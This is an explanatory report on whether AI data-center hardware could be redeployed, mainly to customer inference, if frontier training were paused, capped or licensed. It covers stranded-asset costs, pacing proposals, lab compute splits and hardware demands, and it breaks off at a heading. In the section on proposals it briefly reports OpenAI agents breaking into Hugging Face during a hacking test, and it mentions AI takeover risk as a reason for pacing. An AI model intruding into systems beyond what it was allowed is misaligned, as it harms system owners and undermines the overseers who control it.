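# Whether AI data centers can be repurposed if frontier training is restricted

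## What is the sunk-cost objection to restraint?

An AI data center houses specialized chips and the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. The chips mainly do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a customer or a page of code. Training a frontier model, one that is among the most capable of its time, can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so engineers network them into a cluster that can work on a single job.

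AI clusters are expensive. Goldman Sachs Research estimates that AI-related investment will reach about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States, according to The CODEW's *Daily Tech Briefing* (2026). Most of the money comes from the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers), such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Support for slowing AI development has grown alongside the spending. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies to pace the development of frontier models, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Governments could go further by pausing, capping or licensing large training runs. Here, "restraint" means any rule or agreement that stops, caps, delays or licenses the development of more capable models.

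The sunk-cost objection is that it is too late for restraint, because a pause or a licensing rule would waste the large amount of infrastructure companies have already built for frontier AI. The common reply is that owners could repurpose this infrastructure by moving it from restricted to permitted work, for instance from training new models to serving existing ones.

Opponents of restraint argue that it would impose losses on firms that bought their equipment lawfully, at prices they expected future models to justify. The chips age whether or not anyone trains on them, so a two-year pause would use up a good part of their working life as well as delay the return. Some of the buyers borrowed heavily, so losses would also reach lenders and savers who never chose to bet on AI. And if a government takes away the main use of an asset after the owner has paid for it, the next investor will demand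 a higher return or stay away. The economists Klein, Crawford and Alchian make a similar argument in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). Firms that fear a business partner will break its word invest less in specialized equipment, to avoid being locked in. The economists add that the same holds for private investment in countries with unpredictable governments.

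### Three claims in one

The objection runs together a claim about the past, a claim about the future and a claim about politics. They need different answers.

One version of the objection holds that the money already spent is itself a reason to continue training. This is the sunk-cost fallacy. A sunk cost is money that no present choice can recover. The owner of a $10 billion cluster has spent that money whether training continues or stops, so the amount cannot favor either course. Klein and colleagues illustrate how businesses treat sunk costs with a printing press that costs its owner $4,000 a day in purchase cost, spread over time, and $1,500 a day to run. Once the owner has bought the press, they observe, it will keep printing even if it brings in as little as $1,500 a day, because the purchase price no longer affects the decision.

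Past spending can still matter through what it leaves behind. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) allows that an incumbent's sunk costs may sometimes justify delaying a better alternative. For example, an existing machine has to cover only its running costs, while a replacement also has to cover its purchase price, so a somewhat worse machine can be worth keeping for a while. Like the worry about frightened investors, this argument is about future consequences and gives no weight to the original spending itself.

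Part of the sunk-cost objection is a claim about the future, that restraint would destroy value the equipment would otherwise have produced. That would be a real loss, and repurposing is meant to address it.

Public figures often make this claim about the whole economy. Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, said in October 2026 that a moratorium on data centers would put the United States in recession (Faridi 2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, equated stopping AI progress with halting the US economy and credited AI with 75% of growth in the first quarter of 2026. According to Bove (2026), that figure could come from investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development, which together contributed 1.52 percentage points to growth of 2%. Those categories include a great deal of ordinary office computing and non-AI research.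 The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* puts AI's contribution at a little over one percentage point, including extra consumer spending by people whose AI shares have risen. It also leaves open how much of the equipment is imported, and imports do not add to domestic output.

On any of these estimates, though, the contribution to growth comes from new spending, so a halt to building would hurt this year's growth even if every existing cluster kept its full value. The recession argument therefore applies to construction bans. It applies to a rule on training only if that rule also leads companies to stop building, and The CODEW points out that slower model development does not automatically mean slower infrastructure spending.

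The political claim is that data center owners would fight restraint. *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause*, a blog post from the software vendor marcom, states it most plainly: "Every data centre that breaks ground represents an economic constituency against slowdown." The post is marketing and proves nothing, but its claim is reasonable. Construction unions are another such constituency, though they stand to lose future jobs, not past investments. *The Data Center Pause We Need* (Bernstein and Bloom, 2026) cites reports that these unions are threatening to withhold support from candidates who oppose data center projects. This opposition affects whether restraint could pass and survive, but it doesn't show whether restraint would be wasteful, because people may lobby hard to defend money that is gone for good or lobby badly when they have a lot to lose.

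### Measuring the loss

The claim about the future needs a measure, and a simple one will do. Let V0 be the value of an asset without the rule: everything the owner can expect it to earn from now on, less running costs, with distant earnings discounted. Let V1 be its value under the rule, in the best use that the rule still permits, after paying for any conversion. The stranded-asset cost of the rule is then

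V0 − V1.

Suppose a cluster cost $10 billion. Without restraint it is worth $12 billion, because its owner expects to train profitable models on it. Under restraint its best permitted use is inference for customers, and in that use it is worth $8 billion. The stranded-asset cost is $12 billion minus $8 billion, or $4 billion. The $10 billion does not appear in the sum. (An accountant who compared the $8 billion with the purchase price would report a loss of $2 billion, which is a correct answer to a different question.)

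The owner's loss then depends on V1. If customers would pay almost as much for inference as the developer would earn from training, V1 might be $11.5 billion, and the rule would cost the owner half a billion, about 4% of what the cluster is worth. If nobody wanted the machines for anything else, V1 would fall to scrap value, say $1 billion, and the rule would cost the owner $11 billion, more than the cluster cost to build. So the fallacious version of the objection, which counts the whole purchase price as waste, usually overstates the loss but can also understate it. The ratio V1/V0 measures redeployability, the share of its value that an asset keeps when it is moved to another use. In the main example, the ratio is two thirds.

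The formula is easy to get wrong. V1 depends on how long the rule lasts, because under a temporary pause it includes whatever the cluster will earn from training after the pause ends. V1 also has to account for every other owner facing the same rule, because thousands of clusters put up for rent at once could push prices down, even though a single one would hardly affect them.

The third concerns V0, which can fall even when no restriction is expected. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, report an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue over the same period. The comparison somewhat understates the return on that spending, because a data center that opens in 2029 will earn most of its revenue after 2030. But if the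 estimate is even roughly right, many clusters are already worth less than they cost. Suppose a cluster cost $10 billion and has a V0 of $6 billion and a V1 of $5 billion. The owner loses $5 billion, but restraint causes only $1 billion of that, and the other $4 billion would have been lost without it. MacCarthy and Klaus attribute the fall in technology shares in November 2026, which erased about $3 trillion, more to overinvestment than to fear of regulation. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper hosted by Vanderbilt University, already proposes that Congress turn data centers stranded by a market collapse into a public cloud.

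Share prices are a poor substitute for V0 − V1 because they also include expected profits from things nobody has built. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a blogger's model of a two-year international pause starting in 2028, assumes that spending on training falls by 90% and that cheaper compute (computing capacity) leads to more inference. In the model, AI revenue in 2028 is $911 billion, only 2% below the year before, compared with $1.52 trillion without the pause. The hyperscalers' shares drop by 34% at once and are still down 24% a year later. Existing machines earn roughly what they earned before, while investors write off decades of expected growth. The percentages deserve little trust, because the model assumes that economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040 if nobody intervened. But the distinction between current earnings and expected growth doesn't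 depend on them. Lost growth is a real cost of restraint for anyone who believes in the growth, but it is not a waste of existing data centers, and repurposing them would not bring it back.

### Specific and general assets

Machines differ in how much of their value they keep when put to a new use, which economists study as asset specificity. Williamson describes specific assets as those that cannot move to other uses or users "without loss of productive value." Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, gives the classic case. In 1919 the coachbuilder Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors. If General Motors had then stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched that capacity to other carmakers immediately and without cost.

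In the printing press example, a publisher pays the owner $5,500 a day, which leaves $4,000 after running costs. If that publisher disappears, a second publisher would pay at most $3,500, so the owner loses $2,000 a day. If there is no second publisher, the owner can only move the press elsewhere, where it is worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day, and the loss is $3,000 a day. Klein and colleagues call this $3,000 the quasi-rent, the part of the press's earnings that depends on its staying in its present use. They were interested in a customer who exploits the owner's dependence by demanding a lower price, but the loss from a rule that forbids the best use is calculated the same way. V0 − V1 is the quasi-rent with "best permitted use" replacing "next best use."

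Their comparison of newspapers with books is more informative than the numbers. Newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not. A newspaper has to reach its readers within hours, so it needs a nearby press, and that press has few other customers. Books are less urgent, so a press anywhere in the country can print them, and no press depends on one publisher. The job and the location make the newspaper press a specific asset, though the machines themselves may be much alike.

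Data centers show several forms of specificity that Williamson lists. A grid connection cannot move to another town. Chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks are less useful for other calculations. Some capacity exists to serve one large customer, as Fisher's did. This is common among neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Williamson also notes that specificity is partly a design choice, since a firm can make a product less specialized if it accepts some loss of performance. An owner who thinks restraint is likely can therefore shrink V0 − V1 before any rule exists by building for flexibility.

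### What a data center consists of

The parts of a data center differ in how long they last and in how much they depend on training, so they need to be assessed separately. The lifetimes below are rough estimates based on ordinary engineering and accounting practice.

| Layer | Usual life | Dependence on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Land indefinitely; substations and lines 30 to 50 years | Very low: any large user of electricity could want them |
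| Building | 25 to 40 years | Low |
| Power and cooling equipment | 15 to 25 years, batteries less | Moderate: owners size it for racks of AI chips, which run hotter than ordinary servers |
| Network | Fiber 20 years or more; switches 5 to 7 years | High for the fastest links between chips, low for the rest |
| Chips and servers | About 5 or 6 years in most company accounts | Disputed: they suit AI work in general, and inference is AI work |

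The chips usually cost more than everything else in a data center combined, and they lose their value first. Most of that value would be gone in six years under any policy, which weakens the claim that restraint would leave trillions of dollars idle for a generation. The short life of chips does strengthen the objection to delay, because a two-year pause takes up a third of a six-year life, and probably the better years, before newer chips are cheaper to run. A site with a working grid connection lasts longer, so it loses little by waiting and may even gain value where power is scarce.

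### Running, half-built and planned sites

How much of the money is sunk depends on how far along the project is. The cluster in the earlier example costs $10 billion and is worth $12 billion without restraint and $8 billion with it. If it is already running, the rule costs its owner $4 billion, as before.

Now suppose the builder has spent $4 billion and has $6 billion left to pay. Without the rule, the finished site would be worth $12 billion, so finishing it would gain the builder $6 billion. With the rule, the site would be worth $8 billion, and the gain would be $2 billion. Finishing still makes sense, and the rule again costs the builder $4 billion. If the permitted use were worth only $5 billion, the builder would do better to stop, and would lose the whole $6 billion gain, minus whatever the unfinished site could be sold for.

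If a project still exists only on paper, the company would spend $10 billion to get $12 billion without the rule, a profit of $2 billion. With the rule, it would not build. It would lose the $2 billion profit but keep the $10 billion, which it could put into something else. Real plans involve some sunk money, in land options, permits and orders with cancellation fees, but it is a small part of the budget.

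The largest totals in the debate consist mostly of planned spending. The $7.6 trillion in marcom's post covers commitments over five years, and the $7 trillion in Gartner's estimate runs through 2030. A rule adopted now cannot waste money that companies have not yet spent. Which investments are affected also depends on the type of rule. The moratorium bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026 would halt the construction and upgrading of large data centers, according to Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026). It would therefore mainly affect planned and half-built sites, while a cap on training runs would first affect clusters that are already running.

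Nobody has a reliable count of how much planned data center capacity is actually being built. The data firm Sightline Climate estimated that the United States would add about 12 gigawatts in 2026, but that only about 5 gigawatts of it was under construction. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) The research firm SemiAnalysis rejects the comparison and says the 12-gigawatt figure is off by multiples. The split between planned capacity and actual construction is a little clearer for later years. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, expect a huge amount of capacity to open in 2027 but consider construction for 2028 and beyond uncertain, after voters in many places backed limits on data centers in the November elections.

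The cost of restraint therefore depends on timing. In the example, a rule costs the company $2 billion if it comes while the cluster is still being planned, and $4 billion if it comes when construction is well under way. Each year of heavy construction moves more projects from the first situation to the second. Meanwhile, the chips in older clusters wear out or become outdated, and each time owners replace them, they can choose again what to buy and what work to use it for.

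## What would restraint forbid, and how much computing would it free?

How much equipment would need a new use depends on the proposal, and most of the detailed proposals are only a few months old. A rule that reassigns every research chip to paying customers would leave owners with running machines that need new work, but a ban on new data centers would not.

An open letter prompted many of them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. The signers wanted the ability to slow down but didn't specify what slowing down would involve. Dario Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking companies to slow the growth of capabilities. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를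 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) summarizes his two reasons: AI systems across the industry had begun to build their successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, does not plan to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing for a stock market listing as a promise to admit outside evaluators and a refusal to take the remaining steps unless the whole industry does too. A lab is therefore unlikely to move its chips to other work on its own. The realistic cases are rules or agreements that bind several labs at once, so that all of them look for other uses for their chips at the same time.

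### Moving chips from research to customers

In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed answer to the letter, *How to pace the US frontier*. It offers the government several options, starting with the easiest to introduce.

The easiest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their compute for external inference, running existing models for customers, and any chips they could not use that way would stand idle. The group regards this as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume. It notes that during the pause companies could still generate training data for later use and find cheaper ways to run their existing models. Taken literally, the pause would also stop safety research. The group would like to exempt that research, but doubts that a regulator could easily tell it from capabilities research.

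The next option replaces the full pause with two minimums. For example, at least 70% of a company's compute would go to external inference and at least 25% to "transparent" safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Research counts as transparent if the company publishes its code and results, with limited exceptions. A company could still slip capabilities research into the safety share, but it would pay for the work and its competitors would get the results. The group would start the safety minimum at around 5% and raise it once auditors had seen how companies behave. Companies would also have to agree not to train on their customers' data or buy data that outsiders had generated with AI, since otherwise the computing done for customers could be used to help train new models.

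Both of these options redirect computing. A third instead restricts which models a company may use for its own research. Under one version, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could assist with AI research. A company could obey this rule while still using all its research chips for research, so the rule might free no capacity.

Larsen and Dean (2026) made another proposal in November in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also published by the AI Futures Project. They would cap capabilities R&D, in their main case at 15% of a company's compute. They define it broadly to include experiments with algorithms and data, data generation, the training of more capable models, and all the internal inference that supports these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. Larsen and Dean acknowledge many edge cases. The definition matters as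 much to chip owners as the percentage, because the cap displaces more computing if it covers more activities.

The cap depends on a disclosure scheme. A company would log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the hours used and, for inference, whether the output feeds into training. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. It would publish the share of computing that went to each category, and an independent auditor would check the figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), on the proposal's website, suggests a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category.

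Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway progress in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. This estimate comes from a forecasting model and is unlikely to be accurate to the month. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable regime.

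In its response to the employees' letter, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, finds the case for concern plausible but poorly measured. It proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing and staff out of that research. The lab could use them for inference and new applications, or to make models safer and society more resilient. IFP gives no percentages for this shift, and it expects that "paced" research might still improve models much faster than today.

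Until somebody crosses a threshold, IFP's version frees no computing and costs owners almost nothing. It would take effect just when automated research had become very productive, though. By then the forbidden use might be worth far more to a lab than it is now, so V0 in the earlier formula could be at its highest. The AI Futures Project's minimums have a similar feature. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin around the time when companies would sooner fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether pacing should start sooner.

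### Treaties, licenses and building bans

A draft treaty from November 2025 goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is meant for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any additional training of an existing model using more than 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could go ahead under monitoring.

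Those thresholds are low. AI compute is usually counted in H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 30% of that in a real training run. A thousand of them would need about 40 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all those chips could work on one job, they would reach the limit in about half an hour. Frontier training clusters therefore could not legally be used for frontier training. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, which would rule out most of the experiments run on those clusters.

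Under the treaty, owners of clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move them into monitored facilities, where the chips could keep running existing models. The costs of moving and monitoring would reduce V1, the value that the equipment keeps under the rule, as would the loss of freedom to sell or relocate the chips. But the main permitted use would be the same as under the AI Futures Project's pause.

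An international agreement could be much more expensive if governments signed it in a hurry. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, countries might be unable to verify that their rivals' chips were only serving customers. Each might then have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. If governments paid for verification tools beforehand, engineers could modify clusters to run only inference, and the chips would keep earning money.

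A treaty could also last longer than a domestic rule. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, which limits domestic pacing to roughly that long unless China joins in. A treaty could hold for years and perhaps decades, long enough for today's chips to wear out in the permitted use.

Licensing is one of the milder restrictions. A developer would have to wait for a regulator to review a large training run before starting it. The option closest to this on the AI Futures Project's list is a cap on risk, under which outside assessors judge whether a company's continuing work stays within a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

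At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, so leaving it idle through a 60-day license review would waste $288 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes an hourly price between $1.50 and $3 for a chip comparable to the H100. A competent operator would keep the cluster busy, for example with experiments and customers' requests, and a developer who knew the review took 60 days could apply 60 days early. Otherwise, the product would launch later, and the chips would lose a little under 3% of a six-year life in two months. An unpredictable review would cost more because nobody could schedule around it, and a refusal would amount to a ban on that run.

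Bans on building data centers, such as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill or the local limits that voters backed in November, would free no computing, because labs could go on training frontier models on the chips they already have. Owners of running sites might even gain, since competitors could no longer add capacity, which would make V0 − V1 negative for those owners. But the Sanders bill also covers upgrades, so owners would eventually be left with worn-out chips they could not replace.

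IFP, which takes the risks of automated research seriously, objects to this approach. It describes a broad ban as possibly draconian and says it would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new computing for other problems. It also recommends ensuring that companies can build data centers in America. Someone can therefore support restraint and still want more data centers, or oppose data centers without caring about frontier training.

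### How labs divide their computing

Estimating what a cap would displace requires knowing how much computing now goes to capabilities R&D. The public evidence is thin and mostly concerns 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites a reported total of $6.8 billion for OpenAI's cloud computing that year, so R&D took roughly three quarters, though the two figures come from different accounts. R&D's share fell to about half in 2025 because OpenAI was serving far more customers. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI derives $4.1 billion for R&D computing and $2.7 billion for inference from press reports of the company's finances, or 60% and 40%.

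Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. In the first three quarters of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for R&D and $38 million on inference. In the first half of the year, Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for R&D and $9 million on inference. A company with few customers uses nearly all its computing for research, and that share falls as it gains customers.

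Anthropic has published the newest official numbers. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released days after Amodei's essay, proposes tracking three things, including how compute is allocated. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company included compute because it is among the easiest inputs to verify and could become a lever in a pacing agreement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20. On EconoTimes' reading, AI-driven research used about 12%.

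Both percentages are shares of Anthropic's R&D compute. They don't show how large that compute is relative to the computing that serves customers, which is the figure an owner would most want. They do suggest that nearly all of Anthropic's R&D compute could fall under a broad definition of capabilities work. If EconoTimes reported the second figure correctly, a rule limited to AI-led research would have affected only about an eighth of R&D compute in July. Anthropic expects the numbers to change if labs coordinate on pacing.

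Applying the 2025 split to the present would be a mistake. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than in the whole of 2025. Revenue in that quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. In 2025 inference cost Anthropic 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving customers would have cost $10.1 billion in the quarter and left nothing for research, which plainly did not happen. Inference now costs less per dollar of revenue, but nobody outside the company can work out the current split without knowing how much less.

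The boundary between the two categories is also uncertain. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own services, and the labs may have no power to move those chips to research. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft runs OpenAI models with computing equal to 25% of OpenAI's own fleet. If half of OpenAI's fleet serves customers, counting Microsoft's chips as OpenAI's raises external inference from 50% of the total to 60%, even though no chips have been reassigned. That would make a 70% minimum much easier to meet.

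### What each rule would free

Larsen and Dean illustrate their cap with an imaginary lab, using percentages invented to show what a disclosure might look like. The reallocation cuts capabilities R&D from 64% of the lab's compute to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. Classifiers that detect misuse and other R&D, such as safety research, each go from 4% to 11%. The idle share stays at 7%.

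Capabilities R&D's share of compute falls by 45 percentage points, and 32 of those go to serving customers. The rest go to classifiers and safety research, apart from a point lost to rounding. (The website's preview gives the fall as 66% to 20%. Its figures are larger apparently because they include a small amount of customer inference that the lab also trains on.) Every permitted use grows by about the same factor, 2.7, so the example seems to assume that each receives freed compute in proportion to its previous share. The example isn't based on an estimate of demand. To fill the machines, this lab would have to sell 2.7 times as much inference as before, at whatever price that takes.

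The example uses a 20% cap. A 15% cap would free about 51 percentage points, and if that computing were divided in the same way, customers would get 55% of the total. In the example, the 4% for other R&D is 6% of all R&D, which matches Anthropic's figure for safety work. But the 68% R&D share is closer to OpenAI's in 2024 than to either company's in 2025. A cap frees less computing at labs that already earn more from customers. A 15% cap would free about 41 points at a lab like Anthropic in 2025, with 60% on R&D and about a twentieth of that on safety, and about 32 points at a lab like OpenAI in 2025.

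Applied to the imaginary lab, and counting the inference that it trains on, the proposals compare as follows.

| Rule | Capabilities work afterwards | Compute freed, in points of the lab's total |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on final training runs only | Experiments and data generation continue | About 7 to 15, and the lab could put all of it into experiments |
| 15% cap on capabilities R&D | 15% | 51 |
| Minimums of 70% external inference and 25% safety research | At most 5% | 61 |
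| All compute on external inference | None | 70, including 4 points of safety and similar research |
| Draft treaty | Small training runs | Most of the 66 points now in use |
| Research only with models at least nine months old | Continues with older models | None directly |
| License for each large run | One run waits | None lasting |
| Ban on building data centers | Continues on existing chips | None |

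Not all of this capacity would earn money. Under the two minimums, safety research grows from 4% of the lab's compute to 25%. The lab has to publish the results and so can't easily sell them, which makes the extra 21 percentage points a tax in kind. The rest would earn money only if customers wanted it. A lab that complied fully could therefore lose a good deal even with unlimited demand for inference, because of the second minimum rather than any difficulty in repurposing the hardware.

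The first row of the table needs more explanation, because public discussion often treats "training" as one big run. The final training run is the one that produces the model a company releases. Before it starts, the developer has tried out ideas at various scales, generated data, and trained models that nobody outside will ever see. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total R&D computing at three companies. They found 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The estimates are rough, and a single video model accounts for much of the MiniMax figure, but final runs were a minority everywhere. (They measured spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the actual arithmetic is probably higher. For an owner wondering which machines will need new work, spending is the better guide.)

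In the hypothetical lab, R&D of both kinds takes 68% of compute. If final runs take the same share of R&D compute as at OpenAI, they use 6.5% of the lab's total compute. At MiniMax's share, they use about 15%. A ban on final runs would free at most that much, compared with 51% under the 15% cap. The ban might free nothing, because the lab could use the same chips for more experiments while it waited for the ban to end.

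A ban on final training runs could also free compute used for experiments, because labs pay for experiments to get a better model at the end. If the ban were strict and looked permanent, many experiments would lose their purpose, and a lab with paying customers would move the chips to serving them without being ordered to. If everyone expected the ban to last a year, the lab would instead accumulate tested ideas and stored data, then start a much better run the day after the ban ended. The ban would therefore free a lot of compute only if labs believed it was strict and would last, whereas a cap on all capabilities R&D would free it by definition.

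How much compute a rule frees is also a clue to how much it slows. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Cutting capabilities R&D from 64% to 19% leaves it with 30% of its original compute. With labor unchanged, software progress falls to 0.30^0.45, or about 58% of its former speed. The true slowdown would be larger, since much of the labor at these companies is now AI running on the same capped chips. If a lab responded to a ban on final training runs by doing more experiments, the estimated rate of software progress would not fall, but the lab could not yet use that progress to build a better model.

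The model is crude, and people dispute which input matters more. The evaluation group METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because the company would have had good reason to add R&D compute as its researchers became more productive, and he concludes that this favors limits on compute. If METR is right, a rule about which models may do research looks more attractive, and that rule would leave nearly all the hardware in its current use. A large part of the cost of repurposing therefore depends on who is right.

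### From one lab to the world

A rule for frontier labs would reach only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later median estimates, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Together these make 6.1 million, which would be 38% of the 16 million in Epoch AI's reference estimate for chips in operation. If new chips enter service more slowly than Epoch AI assumes, the share would be closer to half.

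The remaining compute has many other uses. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and a good part of Meta's runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Some goes to smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, and people working on images, robots or biology. A domestic cap on frontier labs would not affect most of this compute. A treaty that covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would subject nearly all of it to monitoring, though most of it could continue as before.

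If a 15% cap frees 32% to 51% of each lab's compute, then at the end of 2025 it would have freed roughly 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents across the five labs, or between an eighth and a fifth of the world's operating AI compute. This estimate assumes that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI divide their compute roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but there is little public evidence for that. SpaceXAI has since begun renting capacity to other companies.

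Two or three million H100-equivalents would be a very large number of chips to put on the market at once, but they would equal only two or three months of sales at the 2025 rate. Epoch AI estimates that the total AI compute sold worldwide tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which means chipmakers sold around 13 million that year. Customers were already buying new chips at that rate, though some of them were the same labs whose capacity would be freed, buying for research.

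The amounts will be larger by the time any rule takes effect. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects something similar for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The two companies would together have nearly 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of this year, and a 15% cap in January 2027 would free between 4 and 6 million from them alone. Their share of world compute is also rising. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, two labs start with 20% of world compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that this can continue for long, because chip production would have to speed up enormously. While it does continue, each year of delay makes a cap on frontier labs more like a cap on the whole industry, with fewer outside users left to take the chips.

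## Can a cluster built for training serve customers instead?

A cap on frontier labs would push millions of chips toward inference for customers, which nearly every proposal permits. The chips can do this work, and many already do. How well a whole training cluster would do it is less obvious, because engineers design the cluster around one enormous job. They pay for some things that inference hardly uses and can skimp on others that it needs.

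### What training asks of the hardware

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model predicts each of trillions of tokens from those before it. After each batch of tokens, the software calculates how each parameter contributed to the errors and adjusts all the parameters slightly. This takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, two for the prediction and four for the correction.

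A single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2024, so Meta split the work among some 16,000 of them. Chips working on different text have to combine their corrections to the model every few seconds before the next batch can start, so one slow connection or broken chip can delay all the others. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of this training run. It also found that the site's power draw could jump by tens of megawatts in an instant, because thousands of chips start computing, or stop to wait for the network, at the same time.

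Training also needs a lot of memory. Besides each parameter, the chips store its latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. A common setup uses 16 bytes per parameter, or about 6.5 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, which thousands of chips can easily hold between them.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

Inference doesn't correct the parameters, so it needs only the two prediction operations for each one, and it can store each parameter in one byte. But it has two phases, which place heavy demands on different parts of the machine.

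In the first phase, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process them together. They fetch the parameters from memory once and use them for thousands of tokens, so the speed depends on how fast the chips can do arithmetic. Training works in much the same way.

In the second phase, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chips have to fetch the parameters from memory again, and they do very little arithmetic with them. The speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processors.

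Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 shows how large the difference is. It is a rack of 72 chips from the Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's generation, Hopper. According to Nvidia's specifications, the rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory and a total memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. It can perform about 360 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. (Nvidia advertises twice that, but the higher figure assumes a way of skipping zeros that most models don't use.)

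Suppose the rack runs Llama 3.1 405B at these theoretical speeds. Reading a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 22 milliseconds of arithmetic, while fetching the parameters takes 0.7 milliseconds. When the model writes, fetching the parameters still takes 0.7 milliseconds per token, but the arithmetic takes 0.002 milliseconds. The processors would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time while the model writes for a single user.

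Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that one fetch of the parameters yields a token for each of them. With about 300 users, fetching the parameters and doing the arithmetic would take equally long. Long conversations make this less effective, because the processors must also fetch each user's KV cache, the data stored for every token the model has read so far. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up about 26 gigabytes. With 300 such conversations, fetching the caches takes nearly 20 times as long as fetching the parameters, and the processors are busy only about a tenth of the time.

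### What carries over and what doesn't

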